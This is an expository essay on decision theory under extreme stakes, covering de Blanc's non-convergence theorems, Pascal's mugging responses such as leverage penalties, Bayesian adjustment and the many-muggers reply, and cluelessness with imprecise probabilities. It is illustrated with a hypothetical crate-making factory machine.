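Refusing to talk to strangers would not protect a machine that uses a Solomonoff prior, because its calculation included the stranger's hypothesis, along with every other computable hypothesis, before he spoke. To find the expected utility of any act, the machine has to sum over all of these hypotheses, and the mathematician Peter de Blanc showed that this sum need not have a finite value. He had discussed a version of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006.

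In his first paper, de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent facing something like a box with numbered buttons. Each button produces a number, and the agent has so far tried only some of them. He makes three assumptions:

1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule for the box that fits what it has seen.
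2. These probabilities don't shrink too fast. For each rule, a computer can calculate a positive number that the rule's probability never falls below. The Solomonoff prior meets this condition, because any program for a rule, even if it isn't the shortest, sets a minimum for the rule's weight.
3. The agent's utility has no limit, and a computer can find outcomes with utilities as large, in either direction, as one likes.

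He proves that the expected utility of pressing any untried button is then undefined. In the proof, he constructs a series of possible boxes whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

If we number all computer programs, we can define *B*(*n*) as the largest number that any program up to number *n* produces, ignoring those that never finish. No computable function *F* can be greater than *B* everywhere, because someone could write a program that works out its own number, *m*, and then produces *F*(*m*). *B*(*m*) would then be at least *F*(*m*). *F* also can't be greater than *B* at all but finitely many places, because adding a large enough constant to *F* would make it greater everywhere. So *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

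Each program then defines a possible box that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far. When the agent presses a new button, the box runs the program and produces an outcome whose utility, positive or negative, is at least as large as the number the program gave. By the second assumption, a computer can calculate a minimum probability for each box. One divided by that minimum is also computable, so *B* overtakes it infinitely often. Infinitely many boxes therefore have a utility at least as large as 1 divided by their probability. For each of these, probability times utility is at least 1 in size, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge to a finite total.

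The numbers in the arrow table grow quickly, but not quickly enough for this proof, because an agent's utility could grow far more slowly than Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm. If utility counted only the arrows, the expected losses in the table would add up to a minute fraction of one unit, however far the table continued. De Blanc's *B* works even with utility that grows this slowly, since it eventually outgrows any computable rate at which utility flattens out or probability falls. A utility function with a fixed limit avoids the problem, because if every utility is between −100 and 100, their average is too. Under de Blanc's assumptions about the probabilities, a computable utility function therefore gives finite expected utilities only if it is bounded.

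A second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes. Such an agent compares policies, which are rules for choosing each action based on everything that has happened so far, and its utility depends on its whole sequence of observations. If, for any level of utility, some finite sequence of observations guarantees more than that level, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If, for any level, some finite sequence also guarantees less, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

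Suppose the factory machine's utility is the number of crates it sees itself make, with no upper limit. This number can't fall below zero, so every policy has infinite expected utility, and running the press, hiring guards and melting itself down for scrap all rank equally. If the machine also counts losses without limit, the expected utilities of these policies are undefined and can't be compared.

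More evidence doesn't fix the calculation. The environments in de Blanc's proof predict everything the agent has observed, so by Bayes' rule their probabilities never fall. A record of 10,000 safe days may rule out many dangers, but it leaves infinitely many of these environments in the calculation.

Those environments also produce the same observations whatever the agent does, so they drop out if we add up only the *differences* between two acts, a method that several philosophers have proposed for games with infinite expectations. This sum doesn't converge either, because other computable environments pay enormous amounts only if the machine runs the press, and others pay only if it hires guards. By the same construction, infinitely many of these differences are at least 1 after multiplying by their probabilities.

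Hyperreal numbers don't always give a ranking of acts. Ord discusses the series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running total goes 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. Its hyperreal value is an infinite positive number or an infinite negative one, depending on how the hyperreals are constructed. If an agent's possible gains and losses alternate like this, whether an act is worth taking can depend on an arbitrary choice of number system.

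Having no usable expected utilities is worse than paying muggers too readily, because a machine that always pays can still rank its options, and its owner can predict its behavior and keep strangers away from it. A machine that can't rank its options has no reason to pay, refuse, or do anything else. Its designers could make it stop adding after a million hypotheses, but its choice would then probably depend on whichever enormous term it happened to include, and adding one more hypothesis might reverse it.

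The argument for putting protection first depends on losses having no upper limit, so it has the same problem. An agent that combines such losses with a Solomonoff prior can't compare protection with production, so it can't conclude that protection is better.

### Which assumptions might a practical agent not meet?

De Blanc thought the most questionable assumption in his second paper was that utility depends only on the agent's observations. This is like supposing a person cares about seeing his family but not about the family itself. The theorem doesn't cover a factory machine whose utility depends on the real crates, including those it never sees, although its expected utilities might still fail to converge for other reasons. De Blanc also mentioned that some uncomputable utility functions are unbounded and still have finite expected utilities, but these are of little use to an engineer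 who has to program a utility function.

The assumptions about probability are easier to give up. An agent could consider only some of the computable hypotheses, or penalise those with enormous stakes so heavily that their probabilities have no computable lower bound. A real machine has to do something like the first, because it only has time to examine finitely many hypotheses. If each of those contributes a finite amount to the expected utility, the total is also finite.

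De Blanc called a bounded utility function the simplest approach, and AIXI, a famous theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, already has one. AIXI uses a version of the Solomonoff prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe the standard version in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Each reward comes from a finite set, and the weights on successive rewards add up to a finite total. If no reward exceeds 1 and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the agent's total can never exceed 1, however long it survives.

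Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to other utility functions but require them to be continuous, which means that a long enough opening stretch of the agent's history almost determines the utility of the whole history. Their model allows only finitely many actions and observations at each step, so a continuous utility function must be bounded. A utility function that counts crates without limit isn't continuous, because after any number of days the final total could still grow by any amount.

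They also give an example of why a limit on utility may not be enough. An agent gets a reward only the first time it presses a button, and the reward for pressing at step *t* is 1 − 1/*t*. No policy is worth more than 1, so the agent can compare any two. But waiting one more step is always slightly better, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so there is no best policy.

A program that stores utilities in the usual 64-bit format can't represent a number above about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. This limit keeps its sums finite, so it can compare all its options. But a threatened loss of 10³⁰⁰ crates still fits within the format, and at a probability of one in 10¹⁶, the expected loss is 10²⁸⁴ crates. The program may therefore hand over all its steel to a stranger who makes such a threat.

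## Can a lower starting probability answer the mugger?

If the program with 64-bit utilities gave the threat to 10³⁰⁰ crates a credence of one in 10³⁰⁰ instead of one in 10¹⁶, the expected loss would be one crate, and the program would give up at most one crate to prevent it. Several writers have therefore suggested that an agent should start with a very low credence in any claim that enormous stakes depend on its choice. This changes the agent's probabilities but keeps expected utility theory. However, a single low credence isn't enough, because a mugger can always raise the stakes.

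### How fast the credence has to fall

Suppose a stranger offers to save *N* lives for five dollars. The expected number of lives saved is *N* times the credence that he will do it. The table shows this expected number under three rules for how the credence depends on *N*.

| Lives offered (*N*) | Credence 1/*N*² | Credence 1/*N* | Credence 1/√*N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 1 | 1,000 |
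| 1 trillion | 0.000000000001 | 1 | 1 million |

The agent's credence has to fall at least as fast as 1/*N*, where *N* is the size of the offer, to prevent the stranger from making the expected gain as large as he likes. If the credence is 1/*N*², the expected gain shrinks as he raises the offer. If it is 1/*N*, the expected gain stays the same, and if it is 1/√*N*, the expected gain grows without limit.

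A credence of exactly 1/*N* is only just low enough. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky imagines someone with this credence who expects to save one life for five dollars and decides to haggle. He asks the stranger to save a five-hundredth as many people for a penny. His credence in the smaller claim is 500 times as high, so he still expects to save one life. Adding up many claims is also a problem. If an agent considers offers of 10 lives, 100 lives, 1,000 lives and so on, each adds one expected life, and the total is infinite.

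The rules of probability alone don't force credences down fast enough to answer the mugger. They do prevent an agent from giving every *N* a credence of 1/*N* or more, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and credences can't add up to more than 1. But the agent can still give credences that high to a few widely spaced numbers, and a mugger needs only one of them.

A Solomonoff prior gives some large claims a low enough probability to answer the mugger. Yudkowsky considers an offer to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. If the shortest program for the stranger's story is longer than 332 bits, its weight is below 2⁻³³², or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the agent expects to save less than one life. But as with 3↑↑↑↑3, the prior is nowhere near low enough if the offer is to save a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) lives.

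### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for credences to fall with *N* that doesn't depend on wanting to refuse muggers. Very few people can decide what happens to very many others. If one switch controls the power for a million factories, at most one of them can contain it. A machine that knows only that it runs one of these factories should have a credence of at most one in a million that the switch is in its own.

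Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. His rough calculation assumes that at most ten decisions largely determine how a person's life goes, and that at most ten people share responsibility for each decision. So at most 100 people decide how any one life goes. Anyone who decides the fate of everyone in a world of *N* people must be among the 100 for every life, so there can be at most 100 such people. A person picked at random from the *N* therefore has at most a 100/*N* chance of being one of them.

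Multiplying 100/*N* by *N* gives 100, so before the stranger offers any evidence, the expected number of lives at stake is at most 100, whatever number he names. Yudkowsky combines this penalty with the Solomonoff weights to deal with the infinite total. Each hypothesis then contributes at most 100 lives multiplied by its weight, and the weights add to no more than 1, so the sum is at most 100. De Blanc's proof doesn't apply to this prior, because a computer can't calculate a minimum probability for every hypothesis when the probability shrinks with the stakes.

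The argument is harder to apply to a machine that cares about crates. A person can reason that she might have been any of the people in a crowded world, but the machine has no such reason to think it might have been a crate. Yudkowsky suggests counting not people but points in a network of causes and effects, since only a few points can control a vast number of others. This extends the argument to crates, but the machine would then have to treat itself as a random pick from all these points, and it is unclear why it should.

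### When the sky tears open

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a low enough prior prevents an agent from learning. He calls such an agent a Pascal's Muggle, after the word for people without magic in the Harry Potter books. In his story, a stranger offers to save a googolplex lives, and you refuse because you put the probability of being able to do that much good at about one in a googolplex. The stranger's clothes then turn into black robes, and a gap opens in the sky. You accept that he has extraordinary powers, but you remain certain that he won't save a googolplex lives.

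This follows from Bayes' rule. To make a claim with a prior of one in a googolplex as likely as not, you would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a googolplex to one. No experience can provide evidence that strong, because the chance that your brain produced the experience by accident is always far greater than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky's extremely generous limit on the evidence a person could take in over a century is a likelihood ratio of 10^(10²⁶) to 1. Even that much evidence would hardly affect a prior of 1/3↑↑↑3.

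The story continues at a physics institute, where a colleague shows you simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and people alive today could prevent this by destroying humanity. You would then be helping to decide whether those people exist, so you conclude that the equations must be false. This is worse than refusing a stranger, since you have rejected a well-supported theory of physics because too much would depend on us if it were true.

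Yudkowsky later noticed that such an agent may still act sensibly. Suppose you see the sky tear open, which you thought had less than a one in a billion chance of happening today, but which the stranger's story makes very likely. Your credence in his offer to save 3↑↑↑3 lives then rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to about a billion times that. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, this gives about a billion expected lives, so you hand over the five dollars. You would do the same if he had offered to save 3↑↑↑4 lives, because whether you pay depends on the strength of his evidence, not the size of his number.

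The agent's beliefs are still strange, since it pays while remaining practically certain that the stranger is lying. Yudkowsky would prefer it to reconsider its prior. If you gave something a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw strong evidence for it, your prior was probably a mistake. The stranger can reply that if seeing the evidence would convince you, your prior can't have been that low, and you should pay now. Yudkowsky answers that people can't work out everything their beliefs imply, so they may discover that a prior was wrong only when the evidence arrives. This is reasonable advice for a person, but he admits that he hasn't specified it precisely enough for a program. He first described the whole problem as "semi-open" and later changed this to "wide-open".

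The penalty causes much less trouble with numbers from ordinary physics. Suppose the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and the roughly 10¹¹ people who have ever lived on Earth together decide whether it happens. Yudkowsky estimates your prior probability of being one of those people at about 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would raise that to even odds, and our eyes send our brains around a million bits a second. If only people on Earth have experiences like yours, looking around a room is strong enough evidence that you are one of them. But if there are vast numbers of simulations of people like us, you are less likely to be one of the people on Earth.

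### Adjusting a rough estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different approach in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He asks how much we should trust an estimate of an action's value, rather than how probable the mugger's story is.

He begins with the ratings on BeerAdvocate, a website where people review beers. The site treated each beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore got about 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 got about 4.70. The second beer ranked higher because three reviews are weak evidence that a beer is exceptional.

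For actions, Karnofsky uses two bell curves. One is the prior, which describes how much actions of this kind usually achieve. The other describes the error in the estimate. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the estimate is *X* with an error of standard deviation *e*, then

posterior mean = (*m*/*s*² + *X*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, with more weight on whichever has the narrower curve.

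Suppose the factory machine's precautions gain nothing on average, with a standard deviation of one crate. An engineer estimates that a new bunker will gain 1,000 crates, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of 1,000. The formula gives

(0 + 1,000/1,000,000) / (1 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.001 crates

If the engineer had claimed a million crates with an error of a million, the answer would have been about a millionth of a crate. When the error is as large as the estimate *X*, the formula simplifies to *X*/(*X*² + 1). For large *X*, this is just under 1/*X*, so a larger claim gives a smaller answer.

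Karnofsky contrasts this with a common form of caution, in which someone allows a 99.99% chance that an estimate is worthless but still concludes that the action is worth at least 0.0001 times the estimate. For a claim of a million crates, that is 100 crates, or a hundred million times Karnofsky's answer. This discount can't answer the mugger because it stays the same however large the claim is.

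### What a fat tail does to the result

Karnofsky's answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A bell curve makes extreme values almost impossible. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a LessWrong post, points out that his prior is about 10²² times lower at ten standard deviations from the mean than at the mean. The post also quotes Carl Shulman's observation that vaccinations in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under a bell curve, the chance of a charity being more than seven standard deviations above the mean would be one in hundreds of billions, so a bell curve describes charities poorly.

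The engineer's rough estimate is weak evidence. With an error of 1,000 crates, a reported gain of 1,000 is only about 1.65 times as probable if the true gain is 1,000 as it is if the true gain is zero. The machine's posterior therefore depends mostly on its prior. Suppose every precaution gains or loses at least one crate, with gains and losses equally likely, and the prior gives the chance that the amount is greater than *x* crates. We can calculate the posterior mean for several such priors.

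| Prior | Claim of 1,000 crates, error 1,000 | Claim of 1 million crates, error 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Chance of more than *x* is 1/*x*^1.5 | about 0.11 | about 0.0035 |
| Chance of more than *x* is 1/*x* | about 1.5 | about 1.5 |
| Chance of more than *x* is 1/√*x* | about 22 | about 670 |

This is the 1/*N* condition again. If the tail falls faster than 1/*x*, larger claims count for less, though with a tail that falls as 1/*x*^1.5, the claim of 1,000 crates is worth about a hundred times as much as under the bell curve. If the tail falls more slowly than 1/*x*, a mugger benefits from exaggerating. Karnofsky accepted this point in a comment quoted in the LessWrong post, where he wrote that the crucial question is whether the probability of an impact of at least *X* "falls faster than *X* rises".

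A fat-tailed prior can still meet the condition. An agent that uses a limited record to estimate how widely outcomes vary will have a fat-tailed prior, but with more than a few observations the tail usually still falls faster than 1/*x*. A Solomonoff prior does not meet the condition. Toby Ord, commenting on GiveWell's post, agreed that one should adjust estimates towards a prior, but thought neither a bell curve nor a log-normal distribution (in which the logarithm follows a bell curve) was right for Pascal's mugger.

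Karnofsky (2014) returned to the problem in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, using fat-tailed distributions. He wanted an agent that would pay a dollar for a reliable 10/*N* chance of saving *N* lives but refuse a stranger who merely claimed that he could save them. In his model, the agent combines several ways of judging an action, and a very uncertain calculation has little effect on the result. It can therefore refuse the stranger without giving his story an infinitesimal probability. But Karnofsky worked with medians, because the means of his distributions were unrealistically high. An agent that maximises expected utility has to use the mean, and the median doesn't reflect the rare, enormous outcomes that a mugger relies on. He expected the same qualitative points to apply to means but didn't build a model that showed this.

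### Large risks with good evidence

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* argues that a low prior for large effects doesn't count against work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The reason it gives is that good evidence can overcome any reasonable prior. For example, the odds against meeting someone you know in a foreign country may be billions to one, but if it happens, you recognise them almost at once.

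In the post's main example, a charity wants to invent "metawidgets", which have a 50% chance of doing one unit of good, a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing 100 units, and otherwise do none. The modest result adds 0.5 to the expected value and the large one adds only 0.01. An analyst then reports a value of 100. The analyst is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random, so this report is four times as probable if the value is 100 as it would be otherwise. Multiplying 0.01 by four gives 0.04, which is still much less than 0.5, so the modest result still matters more. If two other analysts independently reached the same answer, the multiplier would be 64, giving 0.64, and the large result would matter more.

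GiveWell also gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. But in Karnofsky's formula, a bell-curve prior can make a machine almost ignore a great deal of good evidence of this kind. A hundred independent estimates like the engineer's would raise the bunker's expected gain from 0.001 crates to only about 0.1, and it would take a million estimates to raise it to 500.

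The LessWrong post uses asteroids as an example of a large, measurable risk. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen about once in 100 million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. The post estimates that a survey costing about $100 million saved roughly one living person per $10,000 on average, as well as protecting future generations. This estimate probably overstates the benefit, since finding an asteroid saves nobody unless someone can deflect it. But the probability of an impact comes from the record of past impacts, so the case for the survey doesn't depend on someone naming a huge number.

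Shulman showed that a strict enough prior also leads to the absurd conclusion that humanity is doomed. If humanity has a reasonable chance of building a civilisation that lasts, then some past work, such as tracking asteroids, did an immense amount of good for its cost. An agent with a bell-curve prior believes that no charity can do that much good, so it must deny that humanity has such a chance. As with rejecting the dark energy equations, the agent makes the mistake of drawing a conclusion about the world from a rule about how much its actions can matter.

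### Where this leaves unknown threats

The argument for putting protection first assumes that an agent's credence in a threat stays fixed as the imagined loss grows. The agent can reasonably reject this assumption when someone merely asserts a huge loss without evidence. Hanson's argument supports a low enough credence when the stakes are people's lives. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends extreme confidence that a mugger is lying or mistaken. It also concedes that an agent whose credence falls as the stakes grow may still take some long shots, and that evidence may make large stakes relevant again.

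The factory machine has no reason to drop its original precaution just because extravagant claims get a lower prior. Its figures, a loss of 5 billion crates and a credence of one in a billion, are modest compared with those in extravagant claims. If the machine had good reasons for these figures, it should still give up the crate.

For threats it can't describe, the machine can look at how quickly incidents become rarer as losses grow. Suppose its log contains 1,000 incidents, all with losses above one crate, 32 with losses above 10, and one with a loss above 100. This is close to the 1/*x*^1.5 rule. If the pattern continues, the chance that the next incident destroys the whole 5-billion-crate future is about one in 350 trillion, so the expected loss from such a disaster is about 0.00001 crates. If 316 incidents had losses above 10 crates and 100 had losses above 100, the log would fit the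 1/√*x* rule, and the expected loss would be about 70,000 crates. The machine therefore has a good reason to study its smaller accidents. But the largest loss in the first log was a few hundred crates at most, so the machine has to guess whether the pattern holds for losses millions of times larger.

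## Do imagined threats on opposite sides cancel out?

A stranger tells the factory machine that he will destroy 10³⁰ crates unless it gives him some steel. The machine can just as easily imagine a stranger who will destroy them if it *does* give him steel. If the two stories are equally probable, they cancel out, and the machine can keep its steel.

This reply adapts the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal compared one God with no God, and Denis Diderot answered in the eighteenth century that an imam could argue the same way for a different God. Later critics made up stranger gods, such as Michael Martin's "perverse master" (1983, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), who might punish the people who bet on him and reward those who don't. Likewise, for any being that would punish us for refusing to pay, we can imagine another that would punish us for paying.

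Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" reply that keeps classical decision theory. A mugger draws attention to one tiny chance of a great reward, but on their view an agent can discount that chance if there are many symmetric possibilities the mugger didn't mention. *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a forum post, suggests a similar test, in which an act counts as a mugging if the reasoning for it seems to support an incompatible act equally well. This test gives no reason to ignore an ordinary robber with a gun, because there is no comparably plausible story in which he shoots only the people who hand over their wallets.

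### How exact does the balance have to be?

Suppose *N* lives are at stake. Let *p* be the probability that they will be lost if you refuse but not if you pay, and *q* the probability that they will be lost if you pay but not if you refuse. Then

expected lives saved by paying = *N* × (*p* − *q*)

If *N* is 10³⁰, *p* is 10⁻²⁰ and *q* is 1% smaller, paying saves 100 million lives on average. If *q* is smaller by only one part in a million, paying still saves 10,000. The two probabilities must agree to about one part in ten billion before the expected number falls to one life. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, any difference you could write down would leave an unimaginably large expected number of lives saved.

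This is why Yudkowsky warns in *Pascal's Mugging* that a machine's action would be "overwhelmingly dominated by whatever tiny differentials existed" between the probabilities. The difference could also favour refusing, and the machine would then refuse a trivial request as though everything depended on it.

An agent whose credences fall faster than 1/*N* can refuse the mugger even if opposite threats don't cancel out. Cancellation could help an agent whose credences fall more slowly, but only if the difference between its credences in opposite threats falls at least as fast as 1/*N*. So the many-muggers reply needs a reason for these credences to match almost perfectly, beyond the fact that neither threat looks more plausible.

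### What the mugger's words and incentives change

The stranger's words are some evidence that he'll do as he says. Suppose you began with equal credences *p* in a powerful being that punishes refusal and *q* in one that punishes payment. If the first kind is twice as likely to say "Pay, or they die", hearing it makes *p* twice as large as *q*. The expected number of lives saved by paying is then *N* × (*p* − *q*) = *N* × *q*, so cancellation has hardly helped.

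Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether the mugger's words are evidence that he will carry out his threat. One argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replied that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, so the record of human honesty may not apply to him. If he is an ordinary person, he has opened with an outrageous lie for profit. He might also be making the threat only to test you. These replies weaken the evidence, but they would have to reduce it to almost exactly nothing for the opposite threats to cancel out. It's also easier to explain why someone would kill people because you refused to pay than because you paid.

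But incentives favor refusing to pay, because an agent that pays will attract more threats. Suppose 1,000 swindlers would each claim to be a wizard if they expected to get five dollars. Everyone knows that one agent always pays and another always refuses. There is also a tiny chance, *g*, that a real wizard exists. He always threatens the payer, since he expects to profit, but 1% of the time he takes the money and kills anyway. He threatens the refuser only 0.1% of the time, perhaps out of spite, and then always kills.

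| | Known payer | Known refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Swindlers who make a threat | 1,000 | 0 |
| Money lost to swindlers | $5,000 | $0 |
| Chance that a real wizard makes a threat | 100% | 0.1% |
| Chance that he kills after making it | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that he kills, if he exists | 1% | 0.1% |

Refusing is the better policy here, since it saves money and lowers the expected deaths by 0.009 × *g* × *N*. But if the wizard threatened refusers 5% of the time, paying would lower the expected deaths by 0.04 × *g* × *N*. For a large enough *N*, the $5,000 makes no practical difference in either case. The model gives a good reason to refuse swindlers, but the choice depends on a guess about how wizards behave.

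It also assumes that the agent's reputation affects who threatens it. If a wizard has already made a threat and nobody will ever find out what the agent did, paying reduces the chance that the wizard kills from 100% to 1%. The factory machine's designers have more reason than a person to think about policies, because others may be able to read the machine's program or test the machine many times.

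### Threats that nobody has made

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause endless suffering outside our universe. We type it anyway, because not typing it might do the same. Unknown threats usually give an agent no reason to favor one act over another, because nobody has told it which act would trigger them.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) explains when this reasoning works. Suppose you help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when other people meet, and so which children they conceive, and those children affect other lives in turn. The actual good and bad effects probably won't cancel. If 10,000 effects are each worth +1 or −1 at random, their total will on average be about 80 from zero, so your help may turn out to have been a disaster.

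Greaves argues that the possible long-term effects of helping her cancel in *expectation*. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which the dictator arises because you didn't help. She concludes that you should have the same credence in each, so *p* − *q* is exactly zero. She calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. You don't have to estimate either credence to know that they are exactly equal, because you have no evidence that distinguishes the two stories.

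Greaves's argument relies on a form of the principle of indifference, which tells an agent to have equal credences in possibilities when its evidence favours none of them. Applied without limits, the principle contradicts itself. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the principle seems to give "red" a probability of 1/2 when the alternatives are red and not red, but a lower one when you list every colour separately. Greaves replies that this rules out only the unrestricted principle, and that medical statistics would be impossible without some version of it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than she believes.

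A machine with a Solomonoff prior may not treat the two stories equally either. If the shortest program for one story is one bit longer than the shortest program for the other, the prior makes the first story half as probable. An arbitrary choice of programming language might then determine whether the machine helps.

Many practical choices lack this symmetry. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where an agent has some reasons to think one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be better, different reasons to think the other's will, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Foreign funding for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. Swapping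 the two acts doesn't turn one of these arguments into another, so nothing requires them to balance.

The factory machine is in this position when it considers building a second factory. A distant site would survive a local disaster that the machine hasn't thought of. But copying its software there may give some unfamiliar fault a way to spread, and the site would give intruders another place to get in. The machine can't assume that these considerations cancel out just because it doesn't know which is stronger.

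### When the missing possibilities decide

Anthony DiGiovanni has developed this worry into a broader argument in a series of posts on unawareness, which he summarises in a post that shares Greaves's title. It concerns people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at any time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, gives three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on these grounds, we need a reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
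2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect that the ideal verdict would favour either act, or that it would be a tie.
3. Our understanding *is* that coarse, partly because many important consequences have never occurred to us.

He concludes that concern for the good of everyone gives us no reason to prefer any act to any other. A catch-all hypothesis doesn't help by itself. The machine can give a probability of 0.1 to "something I have not thought of", but it also needs an estimate of how much that something would raise or lower the value of a second factory, and the label doesn't provide one.

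DiGiovanni argues that the missing considerations need not cancel out in expectation just because we don't know which way they point, since discoveries can give us evidence about their direction. Suppose the machine learns for the first time that copied software can spread faults. It now has a reason to suspect that copying has other drawbacks it hasn't found. It may also suspect that it notices drawbacks more easily than benefits, which would be a reason to discount the discovery. These two adjustments need not be the same size.

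*Unawareness as a computational constraint* treats the problem as limited computing power. If a rational agent can't predict whether further thought will raise or lower its estimate, it can use its present estimate, however rough. This extends conservation of expected evidence to an agent's own reflection. But it assumes that the agent already has an estimate, and DiGiovanni objects that any particular number would be arbitrary.

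Other critics think the argument proves too much. DiGiovanni cites Ngo's objection that we are also unaware of many things in everyday decisions, yet we presumably aren't clueless about those. He replies that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, which happens far more often when the whole future counts. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* accepts that such questions are difficult, but objects that claiming nobody could form a reasonable judgment about them, however carefully they investigated, is extremely strong. In *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique, so the organisers apparently considered the matter unsettled.

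The factory machine has a much narrower goal than DiGiovanni's altruists. Its goal covers crates from one factory over 5,000 days, and it has records of how earlier precautions turned out, so the argument has less force against its ordinary safety decisions. The argument becomes stronger if the machine plans for many factories over a very long time, which is also when the possible losses become enormous.

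### Holding a set of probabilities

An agent can represent this kind of ignorance with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Each function is a complete assignment of credences that the evidence doesn't rule out. The agent calculates each act's expected utility under every function, and one act beats another only if its expected utility is higher under all of them.

Suppose the second factory lowers the chance of losing the 5 billion crates by 3 percentage points on the most favourable member of the machine's set and raises it by 2 on the least favourable. The expected gain from building it then runs from −100 million to +150 million crates, so neither building nor not building is better than the other. But if sprinklers lower the chance of disaster by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points on every member, they save between 5 million and 25 million crates in expectation,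 and the machine should give up 1,000 crates to install them.

Building the second factory and not building it can't be ranked, but they aren't tied. If the two acts were exactly equal, adding one crate to either would make it better. But a bonus of a million crates for building only shifts the range to between −99 million and +151 million, so the acts still can't be ranked.

Greaves compares several rules for what an agent may do in such a case. A liberal rule permits any act that no other act beats on every member of the set, so the machine may either build or not build. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no other act beats it on any member. This rule permits neither building nor not building, which is hard to accept because the machine has to do one or the other. On a supervaluational rule, it can be indeterminate whether an act is permissible. An agent could also judge each act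 by the least favourable member, as some learning agents are designed to do.

Under the liberal rule, a mugger can't force the machine to pay if it uses a set of probabilities. If *p* is larger than *q* on some members of the set and smaller on others, the expected gain from paying runs from enormously negative to enormously positive, and the machine may either refuse or pay. Similarly, it may put protection from unknown threats before production, but it doesn't have to.

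Many people find this too permissive. Mogensen argues that a permissive rule like this, together with the importance of effects we can't predict, is in tension with many priority rankings in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources (abstract posted by Pablo, 2019, under the title *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*). If the rule permits almost everything, a donor can't use it to choose which charity to support.

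Undecided preferences also make the machine vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose it has permission to build a second factory, plus a bonus of one crate. It may trade both for not building, since it prefers neither option. For the same reason, it may then trade not building for permission to build without the bonus, which leaves it one crate worse off for certain. DiGiovanni replies that the argument assumes "decision-tree separability", which means roughly that an agent should ignore its past choices when deciding what to do next. A machine that remembers giving up the bonus can refuse the last trade.

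A commenter on DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* argued that being clueless shouldn't change what anyone does, because there is no better option to switch to, so we may as well act as though we aren't clueless. DiGiovanni replied that people have other values, such as honesty and compassion, which can still guide them when total consequences can't. That is a good answer for a person, but it doesn't help the factory machine, whose only aim is to make crates.

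### Finding out before acting

The machine can also try to learn more before it decides. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent's best choice if gathering it uses no time or resources. The agent can still do what it would have done without the evidence, and its expected utility rises if some possible result would lead it to choose better.

Suppose a new lubricant gains the machine one crate if it is safe and costs 100 crates if it isn't, with a 2% risk that it is unsafe. Using it has an expected value of

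(0.98 × 1) − (0.02 × 100) = −1.02 crates

Not using the lubricant is worth 0, so without more information the machine should not use it. With a perfect test, the machine would use the lubricant in the 98% of cases where it is safe and avoid it in the rest, which is worth 0.98 crates on average. It should therefore give up at most 0.98 crates for the test.

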